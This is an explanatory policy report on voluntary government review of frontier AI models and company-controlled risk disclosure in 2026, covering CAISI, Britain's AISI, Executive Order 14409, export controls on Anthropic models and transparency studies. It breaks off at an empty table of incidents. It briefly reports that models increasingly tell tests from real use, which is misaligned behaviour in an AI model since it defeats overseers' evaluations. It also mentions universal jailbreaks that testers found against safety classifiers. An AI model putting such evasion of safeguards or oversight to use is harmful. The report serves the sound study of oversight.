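# Voluntary review and company-controlled disclosure in the governance of powerful technologies, and where they have failed

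## What are voluntary review and company-controlled disclosure?

A company that develops a new medicine, chemical, aircraft or computer program usually learns about its dangers before anyone else does. Governments need that information to protect the public, and much of it reaches them through two arrangements. In a *voluntary pre-release review*, a government body examines a product before its release, but the developer may lawfully refuse the review. In *company-controlled disclosure*, the developer decides what information about a product's risks to share, in what form and when.

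Oversight of artificial intelligence in 2026 relies heavily on both voluntary review and company-controlled disclosure. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests AI models by agreement with their developers, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) does the same in Britain. The Next Web called the American arrangement, which covers Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, the closest thing the country has to AI oversight. No statute requires any of the five companies to take part, and the June 2026 executive order on AI security, EO 14409, kept participation voluntary, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

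Governments rely on voluntary review and company-controlled disclosure because companies know more about their products than regulators do. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) examines how regulators get information from industry. Manufacturers run their own tests, hear complaints from customers and workers, and own the production process. Tobacco companies knew that cigarettes were dangerous, and chemical firms knew about the health risks of vinyl chloride, decades before any government did. AI developers have the same advantage. They know what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development, and how the model did on internal tests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that much of this information never leaves the company.

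### Some terms from AI

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at one year behind the best performance on a broad set of standard tests, so a model can drop out of the category without changing. An *evaluation* is any test or analysis that measures what a model can do or how it tends to behave. The paper distinguishes evaluation from *verification*, which means confirming that a particular claim is true. A government laboratory can therefore evaluate a model for weeks without verifying anything the company said about it.

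One common kind of evaluation is red-teaming, in which people act as attackers and look for weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues warn that red teams often miss faults, particularly when they have limited access or resources, so a clean result is less reassuring than it sounds.

Developers publish some of their results in a *system card*, a report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. The developer writes the card and chooses what goes into it, so even a thorough card is company-controlled disclosure.

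*Release* means making a model available to people outside the company. It can happen in stages. A developer can begin with selected customers, or let the public send questions to the model over the internet while the model itself stays on the company's computers. Before release, the company's own staff may already be using the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) calls this internal deployment and describes companies running "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request. Anthropic said its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development" (quoted in Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). A review done before release can therefore still come after the company has begun using the model.

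Internal deployment has no agreed definition. Kwon and Casper include only systems that no outsider can use. Charnock's group includes any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or producing training data, even if customers can use it too. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, found that "deploy" could in most cases mean more than a public or commercial release. A promise to test a model "before deployment" may therefore refer to quite different dates.

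### Why the two arrangements are separate

Whether a company must submit to review is a separate question from who controls the evidence. A company may be required to undergo review and still control the evidence, or it may agree to a review voluntarily without controlling the evidence. The two are easy to confuse because a company that can refuse a review can also set terms for it. Brundage's group found that AI developers usually give outside assessors non-public access through one-off contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

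The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before an American company can sell it, so review is compulsory, but the company still supplies the evidence. When Eli Lilly applied to market a drug called Oraflex, it did not disclose deaths overseas among people who had taken it. Coglianese and colleagues cite reports of about fifty deaths in the United States before the drug left the market and the company pleaded guilty. They add that approval systems in general reward firms for favourable information, so making approval depend on disclosure can increase the temptation to disclose selectively. Some newer AI laws have a related limit. California and New York require large developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but Kwon and Casper point out that neither state requires the evaluation data behind the summaries.

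The opposite combination also exists. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*, developers sometimes give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safety guardrails so its staff can test for national security risks. The general public does not get this access. An older example is from the 1990s, when the FDA was trying to regulate tobacco. The agency had no authority to inspect cigarette factories, and nobody on the team drafting its rule had been inside one until the chief executive of Philip Morris agreed to show the FDA around.

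That visit also shows that a company may have little real freedom to refuse a review that is called voluntary. Coglianese's group suspect that Philip Morris allowed the visit to prevent or soften the regulation it expected. In this report, a review counts as voluntary if the developer may lawfully refuse it, however uncomfortable refusing would be.

Voluntary review can leave a *coverage gap*, because some products or developers may never be reviewed. A company that controls disclosure can share favourable or harmless findings and withhold others, which is *selective disclosure*. A law that makes review compulsory can close the coverage gap without preventing selective disclosure.

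### Between licensing and no oversight

Under licensing, the strictest arrangement, a company cannot release a technology without the government's approval. *Certified Safe* (2024) argued for taking such a regime seriously for frontier AI. Under the least strict arrangement, a company releases what it likes without giving the government any specific information.

Voluntary review sits between them and is close to some proposals for mandatory review. One proposal that the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) analysed would require a CAISI evaluation before release but give CAISI no power to block the product, and would let the developer go ahead if the evaluators missed a deadline. Third Way, an American think tank, wants mandatory vetting by CAISI or independent organisations. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) distinguishes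 review, which lets government and industry exchange information and spot risks, from accountability, which also requires standards, independent evaluation and a way to judge whether a company has kept its commitments. BBB National Programs runs self-regulation schemes for industry, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the distinction holds up regardless.

An arrangement's position on this range determines who can stop a release, but not how much the government knows. An agency that can veto a release but reads only the applicant's summary may know less than a CAISI tester who cannot block one but has spent a month working with a model that had no safeguards.

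### Five things a government may have

It helps to ask what the government holds at the end of any scheme. The table gives five possible answers for an AI model called Tern. The model, company, tests and figures are fictional.

| What the government has | In the case of Tern | What it still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that the product exists | The agency learns that the company has built Tern and that its staff already use it. | How Tern behaves |
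| The developer's conclusion | The company writes that Tern gives a novice no meaningful help in making a dangerous virus. | Whether the company's tests support that sentence |
| The underlying data | The agency reads the original records of three rounds of testing. Tern did far better in the third, when it could search the web. The company had called that round faulty and left it out of its conclusion. | What other tests would show, including any the company ran and kept back |
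| Results of its own tests | Agency staff run Tern without safeguards on 40 tasks the company has never seen. It completes 31. | Whether later versions behave the same way |
| Power to come back and compel more | The company updates Tern six months later. The agency orders it to hand over the new version and the new test records. | Anything it does not know to ask for |

The underlying data are the original test records that a developer summarized or drew its conclusion from. The last row describes a *compulsory access power*, which is the legal authority to demand documents, inspect premises or test a product without the developer's consent.

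A government can hold the power in a lower row without holding those in the rows above it. A federal bill that Kwon and Casper examined, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let regulators demand code, data and the model itself. To use that power, they would first have to know which companies to investigate, and a model used only inside a company has no customers to complain about it and no outside researchers to test it. The regulator could therefore have the power to compel almost any disclosure about a model without knowing that the model exists. CAISI is in nearly the reverse position, since it has results from its own tests but no power to come back for more.

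Testing without a company's data can also fail. When the FDA wanted to show that manufacturers were adding nicotine to cigarettes, its chemists tested tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times, but the results were useless. They then spent weeks looking for mica particles that might have carried added nicotine, but found nothing helpful, and the valuable evidence came from inside the industry instead.

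*Independent knowledge* is what a government can find out or confirm about a risk without relying on the developer to choose to disclose it. A developer's conclusion does not qualify. Underlying data provides some independent knowledge because an agency can use it to check the developer's reasoning, but if the developer chose which records to hand over, the check covers only those records. An agency can learn more by running its own tests. Under a voluntary scheme, it still needs the developer's permission to begin, but it can then observe for itself what the model does.

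Brundage's group sorts AI audits along similar lines, into four levels according to how much the auditor takes on trust. At the lowest level, which the group described in January 2026 as the peak of current practice, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months with a model and accept most of what the company tells them. They may find dangerous abilities or glaring gaps in the paperwork, but they will miss deliberate concealment. Audits at the next level take months, add staff interviews and internal logs, and can catch a company that cherry-picks favourable results, but they would still miss an undisclosed training run. Auditors would expect to detect determined deception only at the highest level, which the group judged infeasible for now. The group estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that an audit costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level and $1 million or more at the next.

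### The case for voluntary review

Supporters of voluntary review most often argue that it can adapt faster than legislation, and this is a good argument. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best AI systems improve from month to month, while major legislation takes years. Some existing rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to get better results by using more computing power when the model answers, so the threshold may no longer pick out the right models. The two parties to a voluntary agreement can change their tests within a week.

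The need for expertise supports the same conclusion. The FDA had trouble with the cigarettes because its laboratory, though capable, worked without the people who made them, and AI models are harder to take apart. A legal mandate does not give an agency staff who know what to look for. Third Way considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for systematic assessment, and the Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that a mandatory gate is binding only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to run it. An agency with so little capacity needs help from the developer's engineers even if the law requires review.

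Candour may be the strongest argument for voluntary disclosure, though sceptics think it the weakest. A firm that receives a subpoena rarely hands over more than the subpoena names, and a regulator who does not yet understand a risk cannot name the right document. The regulator needs people who will answer follow-up questions, explain the background and look for information nobody requested. Coglianese and colleagues argue that people do this more readily in private and without the threat of a penalty. They describe an amnesty at the Environmental Protection Agency, which waived penalties for companies that came forward with studies of toxic substances they had failed to report. Companies produced 11,000 studies. Some said that the legal duty to report had been unclear, but the duty alone had not led companies to submit them.

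Some evidence from AI also supports voluntary review. Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers at AISI and CAISI non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. The testers found several ways around them, including "universal jailbreaks", tricks that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. Charnock and colleagues report that the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. A developer that expected each flaw to be used as evidence against it might have been slower to give testers this access. Some voluntary schemes in other industries have also worked.

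The candour argument supports private conversation and lenient treatment of those who come forward, but it gives much less support for leaving a government without powers in reserve. Chemical companies valued the amnesty because the law carried fines of up to $25,000 a day, and Philip Morris faced a regulator that was planning to act. Coglianese's group itself recommends looking for a cooperative source first, but using a subpoena immediately when the matter is urgent or such a source is unlikely. The argument from speed has a similar limit, since a general power to demand test records would not need rewriting for each new model.

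The central objection to these arrangements is that "the public sees only what the companies choose to disclose" (Fortune, 2026). A developer with something to hide can decline review, and one that takes part can share its reassuring results and withhold the rest. A government that relies on both arrangements therefore cannot independently tell careful developers from careless ones.

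## How does voluntary review of AI models work in the United States and Britain?

The American government began testing frontier models under two agreements signed in August 2024. The US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed CAISI, signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute is housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* outlines the terms. Each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after public release, and the two sides would study how to measure and reduce the risks. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart.

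Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and staff from other agencies may join the tests. CAISI had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements to match the new administration's priorities.

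The 40 evaluations are good evidence that CAISI gets real access, since its staff were examining models that the public had never used. But outsiders cannot work out what share of the companies' models CAISI tested, because NIST's announcement does not give the total number built over the same period. It also does not name the models tested, give any results or separate tests before release from tests afterwards. The Next Web points out that until May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI released their models to the public without any such review.

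CAISI cannot fill these gaps by demanding a model. It has fewer than 200 staff and no subpoena power, and it cannot delay a release. The Next Web reports that the companies may withdraw from their agreements at any time.

Companies still have reasons to take part. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, argue that no AI company wants to explain why it skipped federal testing shortly before a wave of cyberattacks, and that cooperating may keep the government from making testing compulsory. They also doubt that the president could impose such a requirement alone. The most promising statute is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which President Biden used to require testing of AI models until President Trump rescinded his order. The act lets the government gather information from firms about the country's industrial readiness for war, but Ball and Frazier think that forcing a company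 to hand over a model does not fit comfortably within it.

Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company initially gave it only to selected organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos and found that it could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people about 20 hours. Government testers can evidently learn important things about a model when its developer gives them access.

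### The text of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a ceremony for a similar order because he worried that it could weaken America's technological lead, O'Brien reported for the Associated Press. Much of the order concerns defending government computers and critical infrastructure against attack. Section 3, on the review of new models, gave several agencies 60 days to design the arrangement.

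Section 3(a) directs the agencies to develop a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests) for "advanced cyber capabilities". They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see them. The order does not name CAISI, despite CAISI's 40 evaluations, but the lead agencies must consult its parent, NIST, among others.

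Under the voluntary framework in Section 3(b), a developer may ask the government whether a model under development meets the designation, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will receive it early. The government's access lasts up to 30 days before the planned release to those partners, though news reports often described it as 30 days before the later public release. The order sets no minimum, so three days of access would meet its terms.

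Under section 3(c) of the president's order, nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* interprets this as ruling out an "FDA for AI". The centre adds that the same section creates a government test for whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which a compulsory regime would need. Just Security argued that the president could not have imposed licensing through this order anyway, because the order relies on no statute that would allow it.

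### One model's path through the order

Tern, the fictional model whose company left its most worrying virus tests out of its conclusion, shows where the arrangement depends on the developer.

| Stage | Where the company can decline | What the reviewers cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The company trains Tern, and its staff begin to use it. | It need not tell anyone. | That Tern exists |
| The company considers asking whether Tern is a covered frontier model. | It need not ask. | Whether Tern would cross the threshold |
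| The NSA runs its benchmark. | The company can withhold Tern or supply an early version. | Risks other than cyberattacks, including Tern's help with viruses |
| Other government staff examine Tern for up to 30 days. | The company can allow less time and keep its own test records. | The round of testing that the company left out |
| The company and the government choose trusted partners. | The company can choose its partners alone. | What the partners discover, unless somebody reports it |
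| The company releases Tern and later updates it. | It can ignore the reviewers' advice and never return. | Whether the new version behaves like the old one |

The NSA could test Tern without the company's help once Tern was on sale, as any customer could. But the review was meant to happen before release.

Tern also illustrates a problem that full cooperation would not solve. The order defines the models it covers by their cyber capabilities, so a model that is mediocre at hacking but excellent at virology could fall below the threshold. CAISI might catch the danger under its separate agreements, because its testers also check whether models can help with biological weapons, but that testing also depends on the company's consent.

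A month after the signing, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified similar weaknesses. The review could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the agencies set narrow criteria for covered models, or if it was too short to find the risks. The order did not define a covered frontier model, provided no new money, and left unclear who would do technical work such as building the benchmark. The report also warned that a successful review program would fill federal systems with sensitive details about models, which would attract hackers. Companies that took part might face more probing questions about their training data and red-teaming results, but section 3 does not oblige them to answer.

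### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department resorted to compulsion. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5, which was then on public sale, or Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

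The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the legal basis was unusual. The department relied on a statute about emerging technologies and a rule meant to keep goods away from foreign military intelligence. It had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had also said that using software over the internet without receiving the code is not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers.

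Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak. According to press reports that Mayer Brown summarises, another American company then warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. The information behind the government's most drastic action of the summer therefore seems to have come from outside the review.

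It is hard to judge whether the reviewers had missed something serious. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only a few minor flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them without any special technique. Anthropic had good reason to play down the problem, since its main product had just gone offline. But the department's letter contained no specifics, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence, so outsiders had little evidence for testing either account.

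The department began to relax the controls on 26 June, when it exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable became publicly available again the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic failed to do so.

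Meanwhile, the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small number of government-approved partners. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* cites a source who said both the company and the administration regarded the model as "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI complied on 26 June, and said in its announcement that it had shown the government the models' capabilities in advance and shared the partners' names. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

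### Is the system voluntary in name only?

Critics concluded that the United States had acquired a licensing system without passing a law. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, which opposes the administration, argues that no single step amounted to licensing, but that OpenAI accepted a request to hold back its products two weeks after watching Anthropic lose its best ones. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank where Ball is a senior fellow, reaches much the same view. It adds that nobody, apparently including the officials making the decisions, knew what a company had to do to qualify for release.

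In August The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* repeated a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their lists of early-access customers. An official disputed this in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful*, pointing to the executive order and saying that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

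The order supports the official less than it appears to. Section 3(c) limits only what section 3 can authorise, and section 5 preserves agencies' authority under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore demand an export licence from Anthropic without contradicting section 3(c). Under section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not sue on the basis of section 3(c) alone.

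Review is still voluntary to some extent, since a developer may lawfully refuse to submit a model. Anthropic says it had let the government test Fable, so the export controls cannot have been a penalty for refusing review. OpenAI had been working with the administration on the GPT-5.6 release since before the action against Anthropic, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). But developers now have much less freedom to decide when to release a very capable model and to whom, because a company that turns down a request knows the Commerce Department may impose export controls again, although the courts may yet take that power away.

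The export controls also do not prevent selective disclosure, because they can stop a company from distributing a model but do not give the government the company's test records. Anthropic's promise to report malicious activity was the closest it came, in its commitments to the Commerce Department, to a general duty of disclosure. That promise covers what users do with a model and would not require Anthropic to disclose an unfavourable result from its own tests.

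### What the government knows and what the public can check

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline, but the White House declined to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order had classified the benchmark but not the framework. A White House official said the lack of classification "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

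Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people who attended briefings at the White House on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models, which outsiders can use but not download, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. The government would keep submitted models in high-security environments and log who uses them. Officials from several agencies would review the models, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they plan to release.

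That last request deals with one of Tern's problems, since reviewers learn little about the finished product by testing an early version. But if they see the model only when it is nearly ready, the company has less time to fix what they find.

Under the reported terms, the framework leaves out some models even if every invited company cooperates. It does not cover open models, and Axios's sources expected that it would not cover many companies with less advanced systems either. Fortune reported that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, but a company that was not there cannot easily volunteer for a process whose terms it has not read. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published. Open-source developers had largely missed the preview.

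In August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit organisation, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme. It sued on 1 September, as Allen (2026) describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. An early response ran to 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that almost all of the useful content was redacted.

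The administration then agreed with Protect Democracy on what it would search for, but on 30 October it refused to release any of the records it found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) goes through the government's index of the 30 records, which total 60 pages. One was the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another was a draft of the executive order, which the government offered as its record on legal authority. The other 28 were messages to AI companies that identified trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government said disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and also cited commercial confidentiality and the privacy of its internal deliberations.

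Those 28 messages date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were telling companies which partners had clearance more than a month before the framework was complete. This fits CNBC's account of who controls releases better than the official's assurance that the companies decide. It does not prove that the government overruled anyone, because the partner names came from customer lists that somebody had submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. The government is withholding the text of the messages, which might settle the question.

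Some of the secrecy is reasonable. If the NSA published its benchmark, developers could train their models to do well on it, and attackers might learn which abilities to look for. Companies will also share less if their rivals can read what they submit. These reasons apply much less to the steps of the procedure or the names of the participating companies, which a government can publish without revealing the test.

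CAISI has the results of its evaluations, and government officials have the benchmark, the framework and the partner names, but the public has only the order, a count of evaluations and whatever the companies publish. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether reviewers examined a particular model thoroughly, examined it briefly or never received it. Congress and the press would have trouble noticing if the review was failing. Releasing the seven-page framework would not fully solve this problem, because it describes the procedure and not the results.

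### Britain's loss of early access

Britain's AISI also depends on developers' consent, and has usually tested new models before their public release. In September 2026 it reportedly lost this pre-release access because of a decision in Washington.

On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked both companies not to give the models to AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report that Kelly (2026) summarises in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House made the request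 because it wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

Kelly counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), also reports that Anthropic restricted AISI's access to Claude Mythos 5.1 after the request. Citing Politico, it adds that the companies raised no objection. These accounts rest largely on unnamed sources, and neither company answered Kelly's request for confirmation before publication.

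If they are right, the official's description of a standing policy needs qualifying. Anthropic says AISI helped test Fable before its launch in June. The rule may have been that American testers go first, and the British could then have tested Fable within the same few weeks. In September the models went on sale before AISI had tested them.

The episode shows that a developer willing to take part in a voluntary review may still withdraw because another government asks it to, a risk that the American arrangement does not reveal. AISI's skill did not prevent this, although it had produced some of the best public evidence about Mythos. It could still test the new models after release, but by then its findings could not influence the decision to release them.

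The White House later reversed its position. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) relays a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers may again give AISI early access without displeasing the administration. AISI still has no right to any model, so its access again depends on the companies and on Washington not repeating the request. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the British government was meanwhile preparing to push for tougher AI security measures and international regulation.

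## What do AI companies disclose, and can anyone check it?

Because the White House keeps its review framework secret, most public knowledge of frontier models comes from the companies that build them. Some publish a great deal. A risk report Anthropic released in 2026, for example, runs to more than 100 pages. But it is unclear how much of this material an outsider could confirm.

### What became of the White House commitments

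In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, including promises to have people attack their models to find flaws, share information about dangers with governments, and protect their model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer. Sixteen companies had signed by July 2024, but nobody set up a way to monitor whether they kept their commitments.

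Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that the companies had kept their commitments. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoting the original text, and searched the companies' own publications up to 31 December 2024. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest with their co-authors.

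The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came bottom with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of them scored zero. (One passage in the paper gives 22.9% instead, which cannot be right. No company scored above two-thirds on weights, so with eleven zeros the average could not exceed 21%.)

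A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that secured its model weights but never disclosed this could still score zero. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, included a promise to publish anything. Companies also have a legitimate reason to say little about security, since details could help thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company earned the point on every weight-security indicator. The others could presumably have disclosed as much without compromising their security.

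The scoring was also generous in places. Companies that make no images or audio got full marks for watermarking. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation on its platforms. The 53% therefore roughly measures how much an outsider could confirm, but it is a poor estimate of how many promises the companies kept.

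Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, based on the testing agreements each signed in August 2024. All sixteen companies got a point for joining a forum for sharing information, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. But the researchers found no evidence that any company gave the government non-public information through the consortium. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to market them.

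### Is disclosure improving?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much AI companies disclose on 100 indicators, from the data they train on to the effects of their models on the economy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., December 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of just under 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

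The average was 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023, but the recent fall partly reflects changes in how the index was scored and which companies it covered. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* cautions that the criteria changed between the 2024 and 2025 editions, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy. They also scored some secretive companies for the first time. Better evidence of decline comes from companies that stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but it did not in 2025, though it remained among the top scorers.

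OpenAI led the White House study but ranked second to last among the six companies scored in all three editions of the index. Both results can be true because a company can describe its safety tests at length while saying almost nothing about its training data. Wan and colleagues found that companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use their models after release.

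Companies tend to publish the results of their safety tests, but often without enough detail for others to repeat the tests. None of the 13 adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. This omission is serious because a model that has already seen the questions may remember the answers. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so even a complete set of results may not show how a model behaves after release.

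There were some signs of improvement by 2026. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve. Anthropic's 2026 risk report has a section on model weight security, the subject on which companies did worst in the White House study. The report also has a redacted appendix.

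Large companies in general disclose much less. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) searched 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 risks from AI. A company could meet this standard by mentioning a risk without doing anything about it, yet 32% of the largest 100 companies acknowledged none. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The 15% figure is weak evidence about leading developers as a whole, because several of them are not listed on a stock exchange and so were not in the sample.

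### What vendors tell local governments

A government considering an AI product might expect better answers than the public gets. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, asks vendors to complete an "AI FactSheet" with 23 open-ended questions about how a system works and how well it performs. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

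Most of these products were ordinary software, such as chatbots for residents and tools that review permit applications. They were not frontier models, although many vendors build on another company's large model.

Vendors were good at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top mark for this. But 22 got the lowest mark on training data. One vendor wrote that it had used "tens of thousands of images" without saying what they were. Twenty-one forms, including some of those 22, gave no performance results. Most of the 21 mentioned a measure such as accuracy but left out the number. One vendor that did give a number claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", but a city can learn little from that without knowing what the test contained.

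Some vendors left things out because they feared public-records law. "Everything's FOIAed," said one, referring to the Freedom of Information Act, and worried that competitors would read the answers. Another regarded its methods as "our edge". Others could not answer a city's questions because they had built their product on a frontier model such as GPT-4, and its developer had never told them what was in the training data.

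The coalition posts completed FactSheets in a searchable registry but checks mainly that they are complete, leaving each government to judge their accuracy. Vendors understandably used the form to advertise. When asked about performance, one reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which might interest a buyer but does not measure errors.

Kuehnert and colleagues still think the forms are useful for starting a conversation. An official described a vendor that gave frank but imperfect answers because it "felt safe in the relationship" and did not expect a trap. This account supports the case for private, cooperative disclosure, though it comes from one interview. It also suggests a trade-off for frontier AI, since a confidential agreement with CAISI removes the fear that a competitor will read the answers but prevents the public from checking them.

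### Models that never leave the company

A city that sends a vendor the form at least knows the product exists, but a regulator may not even know that a model exists if a company uses it only internally.

Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in laws that give regulators power over certain AI models: a regulator can need information from a company to establish its authority to demand that information. Suppose a law covers models trained with more than a set amount of computing power and lets an agency demand the test records of any model it covers. Tern, the fictional model from earlier, is in daily use by the staff who built it, but nobody outside the company can use it. The agency must show that the law covers Tern before it can demand the records, but only the company knows how much computing power went into training the model.

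Lawmakers create the circle by the way they draft the rules, so they can at least partly break it. New York's law, for example, requires large developers to register with the state. But the register identifies companies, not the models they run internally, so Tern's owner could be registered without the state knowing anything about Tern.

An agency would also need to reassess Tern as it changed. A company that sells a model usually releases distinct versions, because customers want predictable behavior, but internal models can change continuously. If an agency assessed Tern in January, engineers could spend February training it on the company's own code and connecting it to new tools. By March it might be much more capable, although no single change had seemed important enough to report. The rules that Kwon and Casper examined generally let the company make that judgment. Nuclear regulators,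 by contrast, have inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data.

A model can harm people outside the company even if nobody outside can use it. In at least two of the 2026 incidents, the model responsible was an internal research version.

### How the 2026 incidents came to light

The incidents also show how governments learn about harm from AI. In most of the cases below, the company whose model caused the problem also discovered it.

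| What happened in 2026 | Who discovered it | Who learned of it, and when |
|---|---|---|
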